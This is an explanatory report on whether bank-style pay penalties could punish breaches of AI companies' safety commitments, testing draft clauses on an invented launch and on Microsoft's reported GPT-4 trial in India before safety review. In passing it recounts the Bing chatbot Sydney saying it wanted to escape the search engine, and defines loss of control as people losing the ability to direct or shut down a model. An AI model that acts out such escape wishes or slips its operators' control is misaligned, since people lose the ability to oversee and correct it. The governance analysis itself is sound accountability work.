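# Reported breaches of AI developers' safety commitments, tested against pay-penalty triggers

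## What are pay-penalty triggers, and do AI companies have any?

A pay-penalty trigger is an event or finding that, under the written terms of a pay plan, allows or requires an employer to cut someone's pay. The idea comes mainly from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers could collect bonuses on deals that went bad years later. Regulators afterwards made banks hold back part of each large bonus and, in some circumstances, recover money already paid. Some reformers want companies that build advanced AI to do the same, so that the people responsible for breaking a safety promise lose money.

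There seems to be no public example of an AI company doing this over a broken safety promise. This report can therefore only test hypothetically whether a plausible trigger would have caught the breaches that journalists, former staff and others have reported, and whose pay it would have affected. The reported breaches run from 2022 to 2026 and concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Microsoft, its partner and a major investor in it; Google; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The companies dispute several of the allegations.

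### Deferral, malus and clawback

Much senior pay in finance and technology is a bonus or block of shares that the employee comes to own in instalments over the years after it is awarded. An instalment vests when the employee comes to own it. An employer can impose a penalty through malus, which means reducing or cancelling pay that has been awarded but has not yet vested, or through clawback, which means recovering pay the employee already has. Forfeiture covers both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, complains in *Remuneration* (2025) that people often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably.

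Suppose a large British bank pays a manager a salary of £400,000 and in March 2027 awards her a bonus of £500,000. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration* part, the bank must defer at least 40% of that bonus over at least four years, with vesting no faster than in even steps. She gets £300,000 straight away and £50,000 each March from 2028 to 2031. (At least half the bonus has to take the form of shares or similar instruments, which makes no difference to the arithmetic if the share price stays put.) The bank must also be able to claw the bonus back for at least seven years from the award, so until March 2034. How much she stands to lose depends on when her failure comes to light:

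| Failure comes to light | Open to malus | Open to clawback |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| June 2029 | £100,000 | £400,000 |
| June 2032 | nothing | £500,000 |
| June 2035 | nothing | nothing |

The seven years are the look-back period, during which the employer may still impose a penalty. The detection lag is the time between the failure and its discovery. A penalty works only if the detection lag is shorter than the look-back period, and it is far easier to apply while some pay is still unvested. The employer can then use malus, which means keeping money it already holds, whereas clawback means recovering money from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on it or moved abroad.

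Once a bonus reaches £660,000, the bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, so it holds back £1,068,000 of a £2 million bonus. The bank can extend the clawback period to ten years for its most senior managers if an investigation has begun and it notifies the manager within the first seven years.

### What sets off a penalty at a UK bank

The bank triggers apply to "material risk takers", meaning staff whose work can materially change the bank's risks. They include directors, senior managers, and heads of large units and control functions. Small banks are exempt, and so is anyone whose total pay is no more than £660,000, if variable pay makes up no more than a third of it.

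For these people, under the PRA Rulebook, a bank should apply malus when there is "reasonable evidence of employee misbehaviour or material error", when the bank or the relevant business unit suffers "a material failure of risk management", or when either has a material downturn in its financial performance. Clawback has only the first two triggers, so a manager does not have to give money back merely because business turned bad. When a clawback trigger is met, the bank "must make all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount, taking into account how close the person was to the failure and how senior they were.

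On paper this is a low bar, because reasonable evidence falls far short of a court judgment. Under the PRA's guidance, a failure of risk management can count even if the bank loses nothing as a result. That would matter a great deal at an AI company, where the usual complaint is about a skipped test or sign-off that led to no visible harm.

Deciding how much pay to take away is harder. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to weigh fines, financial losses, reputational damage, harm to customers, the cost of putting things right and disruption to services, among other things. Nearly all of these can be measured after the event. For a near miss, most would be zero, and the remuneration committee (the group of non-executive directors that sets senior pay) would have little to go on but its own judgement of how bad the lapse was.

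Under the guidance, banks should consider penalties for several groups beyond those directly at fault: people who knew of a failure, or should have known, and did too little about it; senior staff who are indirectly accountable, including those who set the firm's culture and strategy; and senior people in control functions that failed to catch the problem. A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration* reports a PRA assessment of incidents in which banks had applied malus to some employees. In 80% of them, no senior manager lost any pay. The PRA planned a new rule in response, which is now in its rulebook. Banks must write criteria covering staff who can reasonably be held responsible because of their role or seniority, and must consider, but need not make, an adjustment when the criteria are met. Even with a supervisor and more than a decade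 of malus rules, banks still tended to penalise less senior staff, so it isn't safe to assume that an AI company policing itself would do better.

Some of the supporting rules are still worth copying. Banks should freeze vesting for anyone under an investigation that could end in a pay cut, so that the money isn't released before the inquiry ends, and should let that person make their case. They may also cut awards from other years, since misconduct can take a long time to surface, and clawback applies even to people who have left.

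The bank rules also cover staff hired away by a rival. The new employer often buys out the unvested bonus a recruit leaves behind. If the old bank later decides it would have cut that bonus, it can send a notice that obliges the new bank to cut or recover the replacement. AI companies often hire from one another but have no such rule, so a researcher facing malus at one company could move to another and have the lost bonus replaced in full.

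### The American rule covers accounts only

The five companies are American, and the American rule is much narrower. *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1*, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, bars stock exchanges from listing a company that lacks a written policy for recovering executives' pay. The policy's only compulsory trigger is that the company has to prepare "an accounting restatement due to the material noncompliance of the issuer" with financial reporting requirements. This means the company must correct material errors in its published accounts.

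Once that happens, the company has almost no discretion. Suppose a finance chief received a $1 million bonus for hitting a revenue target, but would have earned only $700,000 on the corrected revenue. The company must recover the $300,000 difference, before tax, whether or not she did anything wrong. The look-back period is the three completed financial years before the date on which the company had to prepare the restatement. That date is when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that the accounts needed correcting, so the board cannot change the period by delaying. The company may forgo recovery only if paying outsiders to enforce it would cost more than the sum at stake, if recovery would break an older law of the company's home country, or if it would cause a broad employee pension plan to lose its tax status. The company may not compensate the executive for the loss.

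A restatement is a dated fact, whereas the UK's "material failure of risk management" is a judgement, usually made by people who work with the person they are judging or chose them for the job. The American rule can operate almost automatically because it covers very little. An AI company could release a model without the tests it had promised and mislead the public about it, and Rule 10D-1 would not apply unless the company's accounts were also wrong.

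The rule also applies only to executive officers, meaning the president, the finance and accounting chiefs, vice-presidents in charge of major units, and others who make policy. It covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, which includes the share price, so it excludes shares that vest simply because the employee has stayed another year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that stock vests with time alone, the rule would not require Anthropic to recover it even after a restatement.

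Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies and already subject to the rule. Anthropic would also be subject to it if it lists. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 26 October, states that the company has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The rule sets a minimum, and a company may add any other trigger.

Anthropic's board, which would decide whether to add or use a pay-penalty trigger, is chosen in an unusual way. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A board chosen this way has more reason than most to dock pay over safety. But it would also be judging founders who, through a company of their own, will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

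Outsiders may soon learn less about executive pay penalties. In November 2026 the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed to concentrate pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief. The proposal does not list the recovery rule among the rules it would amend. But most companies would report on two named executives instead of five or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Shareholders might then never learn whether a president or head of research had lost pay. The proposal is not final, and the existing disclosure rules stay in force for now.

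### Three kinds of safety promise

Regulators write the rules that a bank might break, but AI companies set most of the safety rules they might break themselves. For any pay-penalty trigger, it matters which document contains a promise and who can check whether the company kept it.

Pledges to governments are the most public kind. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In May 2024 a larger group that also included xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a policy on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Governments gained no power to enforce these commitments.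 The texts are public and some of the promises have deadlines, so a missed deadline is easy to prove. It is much harder to show which employee was responsible, because the promise was made by the company.

A company's own safety framework goes into more detail. It is a published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and which tests and protections they require. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. The original was built from what *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the announcement of the third version, calls "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model crosses a capability threshold, such as knowledge of biology that would help someone make a weapon, specified safeguards must be in place. The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered the case in which a model needs stricter safeguards that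 the company cannot yet supply. The company would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This wording would make a weak pay-penalty trigger, since the company decides what "promptly" and "acceptable" mean. California's SB 53 now obliges the largest developers to publish frameworks and follow them, though its fines fall on companies and not on staff.

The third and least visible kind is the internal approval step, where a committee or officer has to agree before a launch. The best-known example is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft were meant to review models before release. Such a step ought to make the clearest trigger, because it is easy to check for an approval with a date and a name on it. But the records stay inside the company, and outsiders usually hear of a missed approval from a former director or an employee talking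 to a journalist, sometimes years later, when much of the relevant pay may have vested.

### What the companies' own documents provide for

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it handles suspected breaches. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version of that policy, anonymous reports went to a Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that Anthropic's separate policy on reporting noncompliance covers only breaches of the framework and leaves other misconduct and breaches of law to policies that were not public when AIWI wrote.

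The February 2026 version of that noncompliance policy provides for consequences up to dismissal, but not forfeiture of pay. Under the usual start-up share plan, unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves for any reason, so dismissing someone who still has unvested shares works as a crude form of malus. It cannot take only some of the unvested shares or any of the vested ones, and it does not affect anyone who resigned before the breach came out. A company is also unlikely to dismiss a chief executive over a late document, but it might conceivably cut a bonus.

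The nearest thing to a safety penalty at any of the five companies was at Microsoft, and it concerned cybersecurity. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into US officials' email through its cloud service. In May 2024, the company announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security. Microsoft then disclosed in its 2024 proxy statement, the annual document in which a listed company reports executive pay, that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus in recognition of his own accountability. He received a bonus of about $5.2 million, roughly half of what it would otherwise have been, though his total pay still rose that year to about $79 million.

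The board cut the bonus before awarding it, so the cut was neither malus nor clawback. The PRA's guidance treats such in-year reductions as a separate tool. The cut also depended on the chief executive asking for it. Even so, the board reduced a bonus because of a security failure when hardly anyone would have forced it to.

No AI company appears to have published a pay term that a breach of its AI safety framework would trigger. This finding is based on public safety policies, mainly Anthropic's. Such a term would most likely appear in award agreements, which private companies keep confidential, or in the pay chapters of Anthropic's and SpaceX's share prospectuses, and a clause in any of them would change the answer. General misconduct clauses, which many large listed companies adopt voluntarily, might cover a serious safety breach if a pay committee chose to read them that way. Reformers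 seem to rely on the analogy with banks without going further. No published proposal for AI companies has yet surfaced that gives the wording of a trigger, the length of the look-back period and a list of the staff it would bind.

One AI company, OpenAI, did have a well-documented power to take back vested pay, but its purpose was to prevent criticism of the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused or later broke the agreement could lose their vested equity. For many, that equity was most of what they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance there, declined to sign and later said he had expected this to cost his family at least 85% of its net worth.

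Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would never do so because someone refused to sign. He said the provision should not have been in the exit papers, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published a second article based on leaked documents. One termination letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose vested units, and company papers signed by Altman gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and told former staff it would not enforce their non-disparagement clauses unless the promise was mutual.

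According to the company, nobody ever lost a unit. The threat may still have kept people quiet, since those who signed and said nothing left no record of what they would have said. This matters for safety triggers because much of the evidence for a missed approval or a skipped test has to come from current and former staff. A company with a broad right to cancel vested equity could use it against employees who report a breach as well as those who commit one. A workable trigger would have to name the breaches that set it off and state that speaking up is not one of them.

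## How can a reported breach be tested against a trigger?

No AI company has published a pay term for safety breaches, so anyone testing a reported breach has to write one first. The nearest model outside banking is Boeing's *Clawback Policy* (2023). It lets the board's pay committee, after consulting the board's safety committee, recover incentive pay from an executive who compromised a product's safety by breaking a law or company policy, or who negligently supervised the person at fault. This recovery is at the committee's discretion, unlike the mandatory recovery under Rule 10D-1.

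Each draft clause in this table completes the sentence "The board may reduce, cancel or recover the variable pay of a responsible person if...". A responsible person is anyone who took the decision, supervised whoever took it, or had the job of preventing it.

| Trigger | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Missed-approval | a test or launch goes ahead before everyone whose sign-off the company's rules or agreements require has given it |
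| Late-disclosure | the company fails to publish a safety document by the date or event it promised |
| Missing-safeguard | the company trains, uses or releases a model without a test or protection that its safety framework requires |
| False-statement | that person tells the board, a regulator or the public something about the company's compliance that they know, or should know, is untrue or misleading |
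| Serious-incident | a model that the company built causes serious harm or acts outside its operators' control, whether or not anyone broke a promise |

The missed-approval clause attaches a pay penalty to sign-off rules that companies already have. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report, a regular public assessment of the dangers its models pose. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide whether to approve a deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

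The late-disclosure clause adapts Anthropic's publication deadlines. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Under California's SB 53, as METR quotes it, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

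The missing-safeguard clause is modelled on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. For "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, it also requires safeguards during development. The draft clause therefore covers training and internal use.

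The PRA Rulebook supplies part of the wording for false statements. It requires a bank's penalty criteria to cover staff who fail "appropriate standards of fitness and propriety". Boeing's policy has a separate provision for executives who commit fraud or knowingly fail to report fraud by someone they directly supervise. The draft clause is stricter than Boeing's provision because it also covers carelessness with the truth.

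The PRA Rulebook also requires criteria for staff responsible for conduct that led to significant losses, and the serious-incident clause replaces losses with harm. The clause's mention of control comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI publishes the framework to meet Californian and European rules. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a "severe" harm. That threshold is far too high for a pay clause, since an executive could preside over an accident that killed 40 people and keep a full bonus. The draft clause defines "serious harm" as any death or lasting injury, or damage that the victim could not put right quickly and cheaply.

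### Five questions, in order

1. Was a commitment in force?
2. What did its words require?
3. Did the conduct fall short?
4. Who decided, and what did they know?
5. Did the pay plan reach that person?

If a trigger depends on a promise, a "no" to any of the first three questions means the trigger is not met. The serious-incident trigger does not depend on a promise, so its test starts with whether serious harm or loss of control occurred.

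Dates mostly settle whether a commitment was in force. The version that counts is the one in force on the day of the conduct, and Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some published targets are not commitments. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a plan for improving its protections, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one would not meet a trigger.

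What a commitment requires depends largely on its verb. OpenAI's "do not deploy" is a prohibition. In the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to" share information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, and xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system to avert a catastrophe. Google could have told no government, and xAI could have left the system running, without breaking those commitments. Companies also interpret their own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets its policy and approves deployments, so a board shouldn't treat the officer's interpretation as final when judging a deployment the officer approved.

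The conduct must then be compared with those words, not with what a more careful company would have done. If a framework requires a test but doesn't describe it, a poor test satisfies the requirement.

Identifying who made a decision can be hard even when the breach is plain. At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If the panel advised waiting and the leaders went ahead, its advice proves what they knew, but they have a decent defence if it wrongly advised that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less helpful because it makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for legal compliance, and a pay committee has to identify a person. As in the bank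 rules, it is enough that the person should have known.

The AI companies' pay-penalty terms are mostly unknown, so the test assumes a strict plan with the deferral, clawback and coverage rules of large British banks. Any real plan would probably reach fewer people, and perhaps very few. Boeing's safety provision, for example, covers only executives and, like Rule 10D-1, only pay that depends on a financial measure, so it would not reach an engineer who skipped a test.

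### Verdicts and evidence

Each test of a reported breach against a trigger ends in one of three verdicts. A trigger is *met* when strong evidence supports every part of the clause. It is *arguable* when the words have two reasonable readings, when an essential fact depends on weak evidence, or when the company has a plausible answer that public evidence can neither confirm nor refute. It is *not met* when no commitment was in force, when the words allowed what the company did, or when only speculation suggests a shortfall. The verdict is about the clause, so a trigger can be met without anyone losing pay, for instance because the person responsible had no awards left within the look-back period.

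Evidence of a breach comes in five grades. The strongest is a company's own admission, because companies have strong reasons not to make one. Sworn testimony comes second. Lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses in a lawsuit may favour one side, and memories fade. Documents such as emails, minutes and launch records come third, because even a genuine leaked document can leave out important context. For dates, though, a record made at the time is more reliable than anyone's memory. Named sources come fourth, ahead of anonymous ones, because they risk their reputations on what they tell a journalist. Anonymous sources come last, because readers can't tell whether two of them witnessed an event separately or heard about it from the same colleague.

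A verdict of "met" requires an admission, sworn testimony or a document. Sources, whether named or anonymous, can support a verdict of "arguable" at most. A company's refusal to comment doesn't count as an admission.

A press report is a good reason to start an inquiry. OpenAI lists notification from the press among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, after which staff assess its severity and look for the root cause. A pay inquiry could begin in the same way. But an article often names the company rather than the person who made the decision, and a journalist, unlike the board, has no power to demand records that might clear that person. In its guidance, the PRA expects a bank's remuneration committee to receive relevant information, such as a review of who was accountable, a root cause analysis or audit findings, and expects the bank to give the affected person written reasons. If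 a bank orders a cut to a former employee's replacement bonus without giving reasons and considering the reply, the former employee can sue for the loss. A company that took $1 million from an executive because of one newspaper story would risk a similar dispute.

Banks can sometimes rely on a regulator's finding. The extra triggers for UK staff in Scotiabank's *Principles Remuneration Code* (2024) include regulatory sanctions to which the employee's conduct contributed. For most AI safety promises, no regulator could make such a finding, so an AI company's board would usually have to establish the facts itself.

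### A launch two days early

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, has this sentence in its safety framework: "Larkfield will not release a model until the Safety Committee has approved it in writing." Larkfield releases a model on Tuesday 3 March 2026. The committee meets as planned on Thursday 5 March, reviews test results that were ready before the release, and approves the model. Nobody is harmed. In September a newspaper quotes an unnamed employee as saying that the model was released without approval. Larkfield replies that its committee "fully approved" the model.

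At this point the missed-approval trigger is arguable. The only evidence of a breach is one anonymous source, and the company's reply does not address timing. The board opens an inquiry and freezes the unvested pay of the head of product and the chief executive. It then obtains the launch log and the committee's minutes, which show the two dates.

Larkfield adopted the framework in January, so the commitment was in force when it launched the product in March. In June it rewrote the sentence to allow approval up to a week after release, but the new wording doesn't apply to the March launch. "Until" requires approval before release, and the committee approved the product two days after it, so the trigger is met. The approval on Thursday doesn't change this, because by then the committee was deciding whether to withdraw a product that customers were already using, and a refusal would have cost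 the company far more than it would have on Monday.

The head of product gave the order to launch. Her calendar shows that she knew about the Thursday meeting, yet she told the chief executive that the safety review was finished. He believed her. He should have known about the meeting, because the committee's chair had copied him into an email on Monday that gave its date, but he hadn't read the email.

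Under a plan like Boeing's, if the head of product doesn't rank as an executive, only the chief executive could lose pay, even though the head of product knowingly skipped the approval. The assumed bank-style plan covers both. If the head of product received a $300,000 bonus in February 2026, the company paid $180,000 at once and deferred $120,000. The first $30,000 of the deferred part is due in February 2027, so none of it has vested by September. The board could cancel up to $120,000 through malus and seek up to $180,000 through clawback, though it would be odd to take everything for a two-day lapse.

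Larkfield published its model card on launch day and had finished its tests, so the late-disclosure and missing-safeguard triggers are not met. The serious-incident trigger is not met either. The false-statement trigger is met if the launch announcement described the model as "approved by our Safety Committee", which was untrue on 3 March, and the head of product supplied that sentence. Many boards would think such a statement worse than the early launch.

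### What "material" changes

"Material" means important enough to affect a decision. Drafters use the word to stop trivial lapses from having heavy consequences, but it matters a great deal which part of the clause it qualifies. In the bank rules it qualifies the failure of risk management, whereas Boeing's provision applies it to the effects. The breach must have compromised safety and also have, or be reasonably likely to have, "a material adverse impact" on the company, its customers or the public. The choice changes the result for Larkfield:

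| Wording of the missed-approval clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A launch goes ahead before a required sign-off | Met | The launch came two days before the approval |
| The same, "and this is a material failure of risk management" | Arguable | The head of product knowingly bypassed the check, but the tests were complete and approval followed within two days |
| The same, "and this has a material adverse impact" | Not met | The committee approved the model and nobody came to harm |

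A clause that depends on effects works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a skipped review would have uncovered a dangerous fault in one launch out of 100. If the board waits for harm, it can penalise only one of every 100 people who skip the review, although the other 99 took the same risk. Boeing's wording is a little wider because it includes harm that the company could reasonably expect, but few boards would say that a one-in-100 chance of harm meets that test.

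There is a fair case for keeping the word "material" somewhere. Without it, the clause also covers an approval that arrived ten minutes late because the email server was down. Staff who could lose pay over that may put their effort into paperwork, and approvers may feel pressure to sign off quickly. The draft clauses deal with this by using "may", so the board can find a trigger met and take no pay. A friendly board could do that every time, but it would first have to record that a breach had occurred, whereas under a "material" clause it could decide that there was no trigger to consider.

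The word "material" can also delay when a board learns of a breach. Anthropic has committed to notify its board promptly of a substantiated report of noncompliance if the breach involves "a material safety risk". Other reports go into a quarterly update. If Larkfield had the same rule and judged its early launch immaterial, its directors might not hear of it for three months, even if an employee reported it the same day.

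## Who broke the rules when GPT-4 was tested in India?

In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. The two companies had agreed that the Deployment Safety Board would review such models first. By nearly every account, the board had not reviewed this one, and OpenAI's directors found out only when an employee told one of them after a meeting.

The missed-approval trigger mainly concerns Microsoft, which ran the test. The false-statement trigger mainly concerns OpenAI, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly misinformed the company's directors that winter about what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. The directors were separate from that board. They governed OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, as they briefly did in November 2023.

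### What the joint review required

The fullest public description of the review process comes from a paper that Microsoft prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process in 2021, before any government asked for one. They agreed that models above certain capability thresholds needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would naturally include building the model into another product, such as a search engine.

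Before each review, staff compiled a file on how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce the model's risks. Where appropriate, the file covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. The review also looked at what the model could do. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, because a product can have filters and limits that the bare model lacks.

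Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review, but did not say when the review took place. If the Deployment Safety Board approved GPT-4 in early 2023, that approval would not excuse a test in November 2022.

Neither company has published the joint rules themselves, so outsiders don't know where the thresholds lay or whether small trials were exempt. Microsoft wrote its summary about a year after the test.

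### From a quiet trial to a public admission

OpenAI gave Microsoft access to GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Microsoft already had a chatbot running in India, code-named Sydney. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". The episode is harder to reconstruct because a user in India who came across a strange chatbot on Bing in 2022 might have been using an older model or GPT-4, and couldn't have known which.

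Signs of trouble were public by late November 2022, about when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly anyone noticed until the following February, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to the evidence, Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. By then Microsoft had opened the new Bing to a limited number of users elsewhere. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met Sydney months before.

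A Microsoft executive responsible for the chatbot had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later admitted that his team had missed some cases. The public story was about a badly behaved chatbot, and few people outside the two companies knew that a joint review existed, let alone that Microsoft might have skipped it.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had run the test without waiting for approval from the Deployment Safety Board. He was repeating what he had heard inside OpenAI. He also said that the board had later learned of the test from reports of Bing's odd behaviour and had done nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had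 used GPT-4, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam.

A week before Kokotajlo's account appeared, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey later gave more detail in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

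In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* how the directors found out. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his blog post *OpenAI #16*. Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

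Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed, after the *New Yorker* article, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If that order of events is right, the public admission came about three and a half years after the test and nearly two years after the denial. OpenAI had not run the test, but its directors seem to have learned of it much sooner, within weeks or months.

### Did OpenAI advise against it?

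The accounts disagree most about what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The same article reports that Microsoft kept the move from OpenAI's leadership. Both claims can be true only if OpenAI staff below the leadership gave the advice without informing the leadership.

An earlier report may explain the confusion. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), the *Wall Street Journal* found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing because reducing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time. That warning concerned Bing as a whole. A later writer could easily have mistaken it for a warning about the India test, or OpenAI may have given both warnings.

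Whether OpenAI objected to the India test affects who is to blame more than whether a breach occurred. If it did object, someone at Microsoft overrode a partner's safety advice, which is much worse than forgetting to submit a form. OpenAI's reviewers would also have a good defence, at least for the period before the test. If nobody at OpenAI objected because nobody there knew about the test, Microsoft's staff might claim they honestly misjudged whether a small trial needed review, and OpenAI would have to explain why it could not see what its partner was doing with its most advanced model.

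The sources also describe the model differently. In the *New Yorker* passage, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey's account and Microsoft's eventual confirmation identify the model as GPT-4. The *New Yorker* wording is probably imprecise, but the difference matters because ChatGPT launched on an older model, and a trial of that model would have raised far fewer questions about an unreleased system.

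### What witnesses said under oath

The India test came up again in May 2026, at the Oakland, California, trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers called former staff and directors to show that the company had put products ahead of safety.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and joined its team on readiness for very advanced AI, testified on 7 May. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she cited Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She gave this as an example of OpenAI's shift from research towards products, though Microsoft had made the decision. She also thought the model itself posed little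 risk.

Jurors saw parts of McCauley's video deposition the same day. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, quotes her as saying of the directors, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. Her testimony is good evidence of why the directors lost confidence in him, but it is too general to prove that he made a false statement about a particular review.

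Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave more specific testimony about a different episode. She said in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, McCauley also accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

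The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. That verdict doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a safety review. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), the trial concerned two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jury's role was advisory. Jurors could have believed everything Campbell said about India and still found for OpenAI. Her testimony remains sworn evidence, though Musk's side chose which witnesses to call and what to ask them.

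### Microsoft's test and the missed-approval trigger

According to Microsoft's paper, the joint review process began in 2021, so a commitment was in force when the test took place. Microsoft has reportedly admitted that the model was GPT-4, and Campbell testified that the Deployment Safety Board had not yet evaluated it.

The remaining question is whether the rules required approval for a trial like this. Microsoft described reviews before "downstream deployment", and putting GPT-4 into a live search engine used by members of the public fits that phrase well, whatever the number of users. Microsoft could reasonably say that the trial wasn't a "release", because search engines constantly try new features on small groups of users and nobody regards each trial as a release. However, the people in India hadn't agreed to test an unreleased model, and Madhyamam describes them as not knowing they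 were doing so.

Microsoft's conduct therefore meets the trigger. That finding could change if the joint rules exempt limited trials, or if a record shows that the Deployment Safety Board approved this one. It also relies on news summaries of the admission and Campbell's testimony. A pay committee should ask for the log of the Bing test and the date of the GPT-4 review, which Microsoft should be able to produce quickly.

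Campbell's view that the model posed little risk might reduce the penalty, but it doesn't change the verdict under the draft clause. It would change the verdict under Boeing's wording, which almost certainly would not cover a chatbot that upset some users.

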